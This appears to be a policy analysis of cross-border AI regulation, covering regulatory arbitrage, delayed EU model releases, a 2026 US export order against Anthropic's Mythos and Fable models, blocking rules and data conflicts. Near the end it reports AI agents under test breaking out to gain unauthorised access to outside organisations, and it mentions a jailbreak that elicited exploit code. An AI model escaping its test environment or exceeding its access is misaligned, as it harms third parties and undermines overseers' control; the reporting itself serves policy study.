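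The same calculation gives different results elsewhere. In China, p is close to 1 because developers must register before release. In California, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, so a rule that cost €50 million to follow would not be worth obeying unless the Attorney General could prove more than fifty violations. California's actual rules probably cost far less to follow.

A developer has reason to stay in a market if it earns more there than it would pay to comply with the rules. Suppose a developer earns €1 billion in the EU and would pay €50 million to comply, so it stays. If one of its models would bring in only €30 million there and cost €50 million to make compliant, the developer would do better to withhold that model and keep selling the others. This is one reason to expect developers to withhold products more often than they leave a market altogether.

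### Five ways to face lighter rules

A company can engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving its headquarters or training, relying on a favourable legal category, removing features or holding back a release. Each of these has at least one documented case, though the rules involved often concern investment, chips or personal data rather than AI safety.

#### Moving the company

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In April 2025 Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect, which moved to Singapore in July. According to Capacity, only 40 of its roughly 120 employees moved, the company dismissed the rest, and its parent became a holding company based in the Cayman Islands. In December Meta announced it was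 buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

Manus may have been trying to avoid American rules as much as Chinese ones. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, points out that US rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI and that the US Treasury was reportedly looking into Benchmark's investment in the company. As a Singaporean company, Manus could also have found it easier to get advanced Nvidia chips.

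China continued to treat Manus as subject to its rules after the company left. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry began investigating whether moving staff and technology to Singapore, and then selling to Meta, should have required an export licence, according to The Decoder's *China investigates Meta's Manus acquisition for export control violations*. The authorities also reportedly barred two founders from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. It gave no reasons, and Meta replied that the deal had complied with the law, as Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports. One Chinese lawyer told Caixin Global (2026) that the relocation and cross-border data transfers were key triggers for regulators.

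Undoing the deal took months because Manus employees had already joined Meta and investors had received their money. By June the early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since Meta took over (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

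This is the government's second move in the game, and China has since written it into general rules. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reports that regulations on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026, introduce "full-process supervision" of Chinese investments abroad and explicitly link them to national security for the first time. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A Chinese developer could therefore keep selling foreigners access to its model over the internet but might need permission to install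 the model abroad.

It is less clear whether this will stop companies from moving. A podcaster in Singapore who works with Chinese AI founders told Lim and Loo that the founders were largely unfazed and still saw Singapore as the best base for reaching the world market. Gordon suggests that founders may set up abroad from the start. If they do, China's longer reach will have made the arbitrage happen earlier, and there will be less Chinese technology for an export rule to cover.

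#### Moving training

The copyright gap gives developers a reason to train outside the EU, as both Lancieri and colleagues and Yew and colleagues point out. Neither paper documents a developer that moved its training for this reason. The leading American developers probably had little training to move, since they already did most of it in the United States.

Computing has moved in response to US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company could train a model remotely on such chips in South-east Asian data centres, without importing any.

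In November 2026 the US government issued a rule restricting Chinese customers' remote use of AI chips in overseas data centres (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule applies to the connection between customer and chips, even if the customer is in China and the chips are in Malaysia. Singapore's government said it was studying the details. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom, which suggests that much of the business depended on customers linked to China.

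The Chinese companies wanted hardware and were not trying to avoid a safety test, but the episode still follows the game closely. An export rule left a gap, companies used it, and the government extended the rule to cover what they were doing. Part of the burden now falls on Singapore and Malaysia, which had no say in the rule.

#### Relying on a legal category

Some companies can change how the law classifies what they do instead of moving anything. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, which they define as conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They group the possible forms under the AI Act by the part of the law that a company exploits.

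- **Scope.** A company could run its model outside the EU and have an employee there read the output before making a decision that affects Europeans. It could then argue that nobody in the EU uses the AI's output, only a human's decision. The Act's preamble tries to prevent this by extending the law to output intended for use in the EU.
- **Exemptions.** The Act exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research, and it relaxes some duties for open-source models. A company could call commercial work research, or publish a model without the parts that others need to use it. Japan relied on a research exemption from whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.
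- **Categories.** A developer could keep a model under the threshold of 10^25 operations by training a small model to imitate a larger one. It could also choose tests on which the model does badly, so that the model seems less capable than it is.

The last of these is less likely to work than it seems, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Yew and colleagues present most of their examples as hypotheses and draw their evidence from other industries. They found little documentation of avoision under the Act itself, which was still new when they wrote.

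Export controls provide a clearer case. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that both companies confirmed supplying advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which the article describes as a gap in US export controls. American law evidently treated a subsidiary in Singapore differently from its parent in China. Beijing took the opposite approach with Manus, giving more weight to the company's Chinese origins than to its Singaporean address.

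A company can also formally comply with a rule while leaving out much of the substance. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, examined the training data summaries that the AI Act requires. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* criticises Google for publishing one summary for a whole family of models that differ significantly. Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, published separate summaries for models in the same family. Twenty summaries were missing altogether, though some of those companies may have a lawful excuse, because the Act gives models released before August 2025 two extra years to comply.

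#### Removing features

A company can keep selling a product but remove the part that creates legal risk. Apple kept selling iPhones in the EU while holding back the AI features it offered elsewhere. Fortune (2025) blames European law for the late arrival of several AI products in Europe, including those features, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's assistant.

Apple and Meta also withheld new AI models from Europe. The reason given, quoted by Lancieri and colleagues, was "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". This is a complaint about uncertainty rather than strictness. If a company holds back a feature because it can't tell what the law requires, clearer guidance could bring the feature to Europe without weakening the law. But the companies were also lobbying for weaker laws, so their explanations deserve some suspicion.

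### How often companies hold back models

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the most systematic count of models that reached Europe late or not at all. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

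Of the 375 releases, companies delayed or withheld 11 percent (about 41) in the EU and 7 percent (about 26) in the UK. The total of 68 cases seems to combine the two markets, in which case a model that reached both late would count twice. GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

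Meta held back the most, with about 26 percent of its releases delayed or missing in the EU and about 15 percent in the UK. European users rarely had to wait for the best model available at the time, which GovAI identified using an index of capabilities compiled by Epoch AI, a research group. UK users never had to wait for the best model. EU users waited once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, but European developers could use the model through its API from the same day as Americans.

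#### Data protection was the main cause

GovAI found that the main obstacle was data protection law, especially as it applied to training on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models.

The EU and the UK have very similar data protection laws, because the UK adopted the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) before it left the bloc and has kept broadly the same rules. GovAI attributes the extra delays in the EU to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If that is right, much of the effect came from the regulators rather than the legal text.

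The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. But their data cover only ten months of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, all before enforcement, so the finding applies only to that period. The researchers also warn that enforcement could create new barriers, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Delays also became less common over time, and no public release was delayed in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies had matured and wanted to sell as widely as possible, and that regulators had cleared up some of the uncertainty. The count excludes some powerful models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that went only to selected organisations. GovAI adds that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier than European regulation, after US export controls led Anthropic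 to withdraw two models.

#### What the count leaves out

The study covers four American companies and no Chinese or European developers. It counts only language models, so it omits products such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which was unavailable in the EU and the UK when it first launched. Counting releases also gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship.

The reasons for the delays are harder to establish than the delays themselves. GovAI relied on public sources and calls its attributions tentative. A company that dislikes a law has an incentive to blame it in public for a product that was late anyway, so the figure of 56 could be too high. Still, the gap between the EU and the UK would be hard to explain without regulation.

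According to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, argues that policymakers should take such delays into account when they design AI rules. That seems reasonable, but the study measures only the delays. Some of them may have given companies time to handle people's data properly, which is what the law is for, so a regulator would also need to know how much privacy Europeans gained.

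### What companies say in surveys

Surveys of companies suggest a much larger effect. The App Association, a trade group that says it represents small technology firms, surveyed companies in the EU and the United States in 2025. Nearly 60 percent of the small European companies said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44 percent of the American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). A third of the European developers said they had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60 percent said they had not.

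The survey's sponsor, the App Association, has a stake in the results. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple, which has been in repeated disputes with EU regulators, provided more than half of the association's funding. The association also campaigns against European-style rules, and warns in *Antitrust at a Crossroads* that capital and talent will leave the United States if American policymakers copy the EU's approach. None of this proves the survey wrong, but companies that join a lobby group may be more annoyed by regulation than those that don't.

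The American figure is more useful because those companies reported delays without a general federal AI law. Most of the European figure could therefore reflect burdens that companies face in both places, leaving a gap of about 16 percentage points that could be specific to Europe. Even that gap isn't all due to AI law, because respondents blamed both data handling and safety checks for the features they had cut. The survey is consistent with GovAI on this point.

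The two sets of numbers also measure different things. GovAI counted releases, so a company with one late model out of twenty would have a 5 percent delay rate. The App Association counted companies, so the same company would count as having experienced a delay. A survey result of 60 percent and a release count of 11 percent can therefore both be correct. For frontier models, GovAI's count is the better guide because it covers the companies that build them and doesn't depend on how managers felt when they were surveyed.

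### How large arbitrage has been

On this evidence, arbitrage against AI rules has been modest. About nine in ten of the big four's models reached the EU at the same time as the United States, and by early 2026 all the public releases did. Most of the delays were not evasion in Lancieri and colleagues' sense, because a company that withholds a model from the EU isn't serving European customers from somewhere else. The Chinese government reversed the sale that followed the best-known relocation.

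Arbitrage around export and investment controls appears to be larger than arbitrage around rules that mainly add paperwork. Companies moved staff, rented chips abroad and sold through subsidiaries, and the US and Chinese governments both considered this serious enough to extend their rules. More money is at stake, and the controls can deny a company a whole technology.

These judgements probably understate the total, since developers have no reason to announce successful arbitrage, such as training a model to stay just under a threshold. Nobody has published a count of such cases. The EU has also enforced its frontier rules for only four months, so there has been little time for evasion to come to light.

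The probabilities needed for deterrence may also be low because the rules cost little to follow. If complying cost our illustrative developer €500 million instead of €50 million, the probability of being caught would have to exceed 83 percent for the maximum fine alone to deter a violation, or 31 percent if the developer also faced removal from the market. More demanding rules make arbitrage more attractive unless enforcement improves too. If countries adopted strong rules without coordinating, both rules and enforcement would be stronger than they are now, so arbitrage would not necessarily grow. It would grow wherever a government demanded much more of developers without hiring the people to check compliance.

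## When obeying one country means breaking another's rules

Regulatory arbitrage depends on gaps between countries' rules. Where the rules overlap, a developer has to obey several countries' rules at once, and how hard that is depends on how compatible the rules are.

Sometimes two countries simply require the same work twice. A developer might test once whether its model can help with cyberattacks, write up the results for the EU's AI Office, and then write them up again in another format for the South Korean ministry. This adds paperwork but doesn't change the model. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that don't know which frameworks to follow or which auditors to hire. It calls for more "regulatory interoperability", meaning intentional overlap and consistency between rules.

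In other cases the duties differ, but a company that meets the strictest one meets them all. California and the EU, for example, set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a developer that reported every incident to every authority within a day would probably meet both.

Sometimes no single version of a product can satisfy two countries' rules. For example, one country might require developers to keep users' conversations for at least 30 days, so that they can look for attempts at misuse, while another requires developers to delete them within seven.

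The test is whether there is any product that every rule permits. If P₁ is the set of products that the first country allows, P₂ the set that the second allows, and so on, a common version is possible only if some product belongs to all the sets:

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ ≠ ∅

Two minimum requirements never contradict each other, because meeting the higher one satisfies both. Likewise, staying under the lower of two maximums satisfies both. Rules conflict only when one country's minimum is higher than another's maximum, or when one country requires what another forbids. Strictness alone therefore doesn't create conflicts. If five countries all set very high minimums, a product that met the highest ones would be expensive but legal in all five.

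If no single version of a product satisfies every country's rules, the company can still comply, at extra cost, by making separate versions, as long as each country's rules cover only what the company does there. Separate versions don't resolve the conflict when one country requires and another forbids the same act, such as handing a particular file to a particular official.

### What separate versions cost

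Suppose a company could sell an AI product in five markets, and that adapting it to one country's rules costs €40 million.

| Market | Earnings before adaptation | Left after paying for its own version |
|---|---|---|
| A | €900 million | €860 million |
| B | €600 million | €560 million |
| C | €200 million | €160 million |
| D | €60 million | €20 million |
| E | €25 million | −€15 million |

With a version for each market, the company would build four, make €1,600 million and leave market E without the product. With one version for all five, it would pay the €40 million only once, but the product would carry every country's restrictions and so would sell less well. If x is the share of earnings that the company loses this way, the common version is better when

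1,785 × (1 − x) − 40 > 1,600, which gives x < 145 / 1,785 ≈ 8.1%

A common version would still be worthwhile if it drove away 5 percent of customers, but not if it drove away 10 percent. The Brussels effect depends on this calculation. Apple could put the EU's connector in every iPhone because hardly anyone outside Europe stopped buying iPhones over the change. A chatbot that followed every country's rules on political speech would lose far more than 8 percent of its customers, the break-even point.

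A company can also sell one version of its product in several countries. If D and E shared a version, the company would earn more than by serving D alone, unless sharing cost it over 29 percent of its earnings there. E would then keep the product. Small countries can therefore protect themselves a little by having similar rules, even if none of them has much influence over the company.

The 8.1 percent figure depends heavily on the cost of a version, which is much higher if a rule affects how the model is trained. If each version cost €400 million, only A and B would be worth serving separately, for a total profit of €700 million, and the company would prefer a common version unless that reduced earnings by more than about 38 percent. But if the rules conflicted and no common version were possible, C, D and E would lose the product. Even a version shared by those three would cost more than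 the €285 million they would bring in together.

### The June 2026 order against Mythos and Fable

The clearest recent case of one state's rule affecting another's business began with Anthropic's AI model Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. European finance ministers wanted their banks to have access so the banks could check their own systems.

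Any final decision on EU access to Anthropic's Mythos model would probably need the US government's approval, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story from 28 May carried by the Miami Herald. The White House had recently rejected, on security grounds, Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations.

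That weekend Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). A source told Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, that the two sides still had to agree on terms and on a secure way for the Europeans to use the model.

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

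Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

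#### The government's reasons

The letter cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic objected that the finding was minor. It reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

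Most public detail about the trigger for the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look minor. The government never published its technical reasoning. But Anthropic's complaint about procedure doesn't depend on who was right about the jailbreak. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts, and that this order had not followed such a process.

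InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, quotes White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release as soon as possible. So the administration seems to have used an export control as a makeshift safety recall, since no general federal AI law let it order one directly.

#### How access came back

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos, an industrial-cybersecurity company, and Cisco kept access to an earlier preview of Mythos despite the shutdown. ENISA was still negotiating the terms, so it probably lost an offer of access rather than a working account.

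On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Bloomberg. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, put the number at more than 100 American institutions. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

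The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to hunt for security problems in its models and fix them, to work on standards for later models and to tell the government about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic had also trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Because one government objected, Fable's users around the world got the stricter product. This matches the common version in the example above, except that Washington set the terms instead of Brussels.

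Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations for longer, while Anthropic worked with the US government on adding domestic and foreign partners. On 10 September, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access and was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

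### A regulator that needs another state's permission

ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence and doesn't have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly didn't get Mythos 5.1 either, even though it was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

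A public authority in this position can't choose when to test whether a model is dangerous, although testing is most useful before release. It also can't count on finishing its tests, because the June order cut off users within hours. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* similarly argues that defenders benefit from these models only if their access is reliable.

The dates don't support blaming the US order for the whole delay. About 102 days passed between Anthropic's offer and the Commission's confirmation, and the export controls were in force for 18 of them. The Europeans had no secure platform ready, and the Commission and ENISA expect to finish building one by the end of 2026. Washington may have caused some of the remaining delay, since Anthropic was still clearing foreign partners with it after June, but no public source shows how much.

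OpenAI's conduct is also evidence against the idea that Washington controls everything. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a warning about its cyber capabilities, and ENISA had access to it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Both companies are American and both models raised the same kind of concern, so the difference is probably partly due to the companies' own choices, or to lessons officials learned over the summer.

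The episode also isn't evidence that the AI Act failed, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, almost five weeks after the US lifted its controls. Anthropic broke no enforceable European order when it withheld Mythos in June. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reported that a Commission spokesman had said in the spring that the EU would make sure it got access once its powers began, if it needed to. The EU got access five weeks after those powers began. The threat may have worked, or the negotiations may have been nearly finished anyway, and the Commission hasn't said which.

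ENISA got access for its testing by agreement, so it seems a stretch for The Next Web to treat that testing as an early example of the AI Act in operation. The AI Office has its own power to test models but has so far only asked for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent its October questions about the escaped agents after deciding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient.

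#### The same order after August

If the US reissued the June order now and the Commission demanded to evaluate the model under the AI Act, the provider would face a true conflict between US and EU rules. It would risk a fine if it refused the Commission access, and the US order would forbid it to give access to any foreign national. A special European version of the model would not help, because the Commission would be demanding the access that the order forbade.

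The Commission could try to avoid the conflict by appointing Americans as its outside experts, but they would have to report to European officials, and the US might well object to that too. The company could withdraw the model from the EU. It could also argue that a model available only to a few approved partners was never on the EU market.

An American company that had run out of legal arguments would almost certainly obey the US government. A person who wilfully breaks US export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, while a company that breaks the AI Act faces a fine. When two rules truly conflict, a company tends to obey the state that has more power over it, and for now most of the leading developers have their staff and headquarters in the United States.

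The order also pushed companies to consider checking their users' nationality, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A developer that could do so reliably could keep serving Americans during the next such order. An export ban would then do less harm to the US, which might make the US government more willing to impose one.

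### Rules against obeying foreign rules

A government can deliberately create a conflict by forbidding companies to comply with another country's law, a measure lawyers call a blocking rule. A company facing a strict foreign law could otherwise comply and absorb the cost, but a blocking rule makes that compliance an offence at home.

In 1996 the EU adopted a blocking rule that forbade European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, such as those on trade with Cuba. It extended the rule in 2018 after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total still left a large Iranian gas project that year, because staying would have put its American business at risk. Most large companies facing this conflict between European and US law also left Iran.

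China has built a stronger version. Its 2021 rules covered foreign measures that improperly stopped Chinese parties from trading with third countries, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. In April 2026 the government published two broader regulations, Decree 834 on threats to China's supply chains and Decree 835 on foreign states' "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction". Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) gives the official definition of this term as foreign actions that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the legitimate rights of its citizens and organisations.

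Decree 835 provides for a "malicious entity list", civil remedies and injunctions against enforcing foreign measures, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry has since issued its first blocking order, directed at US sanctions, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

A company that does business in both countries and is subject to such an order can't obey both the sanctions and the order against following them. Making two versions of its product doesn't help, because the dispute is over whether to deal with a particular customer. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) warns multinational companies about this risk.

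AI rules have not yet directly caused this kind of conflict. The one most likely to do so is the US rule of November 2026 that restricts Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips. If Beijing ordered companies not to follow it, a cloud provider with business in China would have to break one law or the other, while a Malaysian data centre without Chinese interests could ignore the order. The EU's AI Act is a less likely target because it applies to Chinese developers mainly when they choose to sell in Europe, which is hard to call a violation of international law. But the wording of China's rules gives officials considerable freedom to interpret them, and the European Chamber of Commerce in China complained about their "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", the South China Morning Post reported.

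Blocking rules matter more when countries have strong AI rules, because governments then apply their laws abroad more often and have more foreign laws to block. They also make it risky for a developer to save money by following the strictest country's standard everywhere, because its own government might have told it not to comply with that standard.

### Speech, privacy and uniform products

The United States has issued a softer warning along the same lines. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, told technology companies in a letter that censoring Americans or reducing their security to satisfy foreign governments might break American law. He named the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and two British laws, one on online safety and one that can require companies to weaken encryption.

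The FTC worried mostly that companies would simplify compliance by adopting a single global policy on content or security (Skadden, *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, 2025). According to IAPP, Ferguson accepted that the foreign laws would mainly affect those countries' own markets.

A platform could therefore satisfy both authorities by moderating posts one way for Europeans and another way for Americans. On content, the FTC's warning only makes compliance more expensive. Because the warning makes a common version legally risky, the company in the five-market example would have to consider separate versions even if a common one cost it only 2 or 3 percent of its earnings.

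Encryption is harder to divide by country, because weakening it for British users would also expose the Americans who write to them. A British demand to weaken it could create a true conflict if the FTC's legal theory is right, but IAPP calls the theory novel, and a warning letter isn't a court ruling. A conversation with a chatbot usually has only one human participant, so AI developers can separate users by country more easily than messaging companies can.

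Companies can mostly follow Chinese content rules without breaking European law, even though the rules seem to clash with European values. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings can be legal in the EU, because no European law requires a private company's model to answer the question. A Chinese-compliant version could in principle be sold in both places, but few Europeans would want it. The sensible choice is therefore one model with different filters for each market, though this costs money.

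Personal data is more expensive to separate. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because the company let staff in China access Europeans' data without showing that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok can satisfy European law by keeping the data, and access to it, out of China. It says it is spending €12 billion over ten years on a programme to protect European data. That is far more than the €40 million in the example, though TikTok's programme covers much more than one legal requirement.

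Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the EU's AI Office asked a Chinese developer that sells in Europe for training data records stored in Hangzhou, and Beijing refused approval, the developer would face a European fine for withholding the records or a Chinese penalty for handing them over. It could not avoid this conflict by changing its product.

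Whether this would happen depends on untested questions, including whether Chinese officials would count the AI Office as a law enforcement body. The developer could reduce the risk by keeping a copy of its compliance records in Europe from the start, if Chinese export rules allow it. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* advises companies to also consider Decree 835 when they transfer data across borders. A European authority would be waiting for another government's permission, as with ENISA and Mythos.

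### How governments eased the clash over cloud data

An older dispute, over emails and other data that American cloud companies store in Europe, shows that states can defuse a true conflict without making their laws the same. The CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed after the Microsoft case, required the companies to comply with US warrants for this data, but it settled the question only under US law.

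Two months later the GDPR took effect. Under its Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance between police forces. The regulation allows transfers on some other grounds, but European data protection authorities concluded in 2019 that these would rarely justify answering a US warrant directly. A provider that received a warrant for a European's emails could therefore face contempt of court in the United States if it refused, or an EU fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover if it complied.

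The two laws conflicted over a single act, so no version of the email service could satisfy both once the warrant had arrived. A provider could avoid the problem beforehand by designing the service so that only the customer holds the encryption keys. The provider would then have nothing readable to hand over, and the CLOUD Act gave investigators no new power to force decryption.

The CLOUD Act also allows the United States to sign agreements under which each side removes the legal barriers that stop its companies from answering the other's orders. Britain signed one in 2019, and it took effect in 2022. British police investigating a serious crime can now send an order straight to an American company, but they may not use it to target people in the United States. Australia has a similar agreement. Both countries agreed with the United States on which orders to honour and which people could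 not be targeted, without having to copy American privacy law.

The Act also lets a provider ask a US court to cancel or change an order that would make it break the law of a country with such an agreement, if the customer isn't American and doesn't live in the United States. The court then weighs the interests of both countries. Providers have weaker protection when the customer is in a country without an agreement, as most EU citizens are. The EU and the United States began negotiating an agreement in 2019 but still had none several years later. The legal conflict remains for Europeans, and companies tolerate it partly because few cases have forced them to choose which country's law to break.

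AI developers may find these conflicts harder to manage. The usual technical workaround is a poor fit for a chatbot, because the provider's computers normally have to read a question to answer it. Safety practices add to the problem, since a developer that keeps conversations has more to hand over. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for Fable 5 to look for misuse, and said the policy hurt it somewhat with customers. If one government wants developers to watch their users more closely for signs of danger, there will be more records for another government to demand.

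## Which frontier risks no national regime covers

Two countries' rules can conflict only over conduct that both regulate. Some risks from frontier models come from conduct that hardly any country regulates, so a developer could obey every AI law in force and still create those risks.

To estimate *coverage*, the share of a given risk that at least one enforced rule reaches, divide the risk into the routes by which harm could happen and give each route a weight wᵢ, its share of the whole. Then

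coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if at least one regime enforces a rule on route i, and 0 if none does.

Suppose that 50 percent of the risk of AI-driven cyberattacks comes from models on public sale, 25 percent from models that developers keep in-house, 15 percent from military systems and 10 percent from models too small to trigger safety rules. Nobody knows the real shares. If three strict regimes all regulate only models on public sale, they cover 50 percent of the risk, even if they double every fine. Enforcing even a modest rule on in-house models would raise coverage to 75 percent.

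The overlap has some value. If each of the three regimes has an 80 percent chance of catching a dangerous public model, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. Together they deal with about 49.6 percent of the total risk, but one regime with the same 80 percent success rate on every route would deal with 80 percent.

### The test agents that reached real companies

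In 2026, AI agents under test at three American developers got into the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, in July. OpenAI later confirmed that some of its systems had also infiltrated RubyGems, a software package site, in May. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files.

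Anthropic began reviewing its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day the review began. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, in incidents going back to April. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes Google's September disclosure that a Gemini model had reached the systems of three companies during a test.

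| Incident | Affected organisations | European Commission | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | RubyGems was already responding on 12 May | Knew by September, but had no formal report | September |
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July | Heard from OpenAI before the public did, according to an official | 21 July |
| Anthropic, from April | Anthropic began notifying them on 27 July | Heard from Anthropic before the public did, according to an official | 30 July |

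At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic had not reviewed its old tests, perhaps nobody would have known. A law that relies on victims to report attacks would have missed both cases.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incidents. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. But on 31 July a Commission official told reporters that the Commission had been "informed by the two providers of incidents bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) also reports that both companies informed EU officials. Both accounts could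 be true if the companies told the Commission but the Commission did not tell Parliament.

According to Uuk's summary, the European Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and where, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's first requests to the leading developers had already covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss of control.

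### Internal deployment

The agents were being tested when they reached those organisations. *Internal deployment* means a developer's own use or testing of a model before, or without, public release. Most AI rules don't cover it because they apply only once a company sells or offers something.

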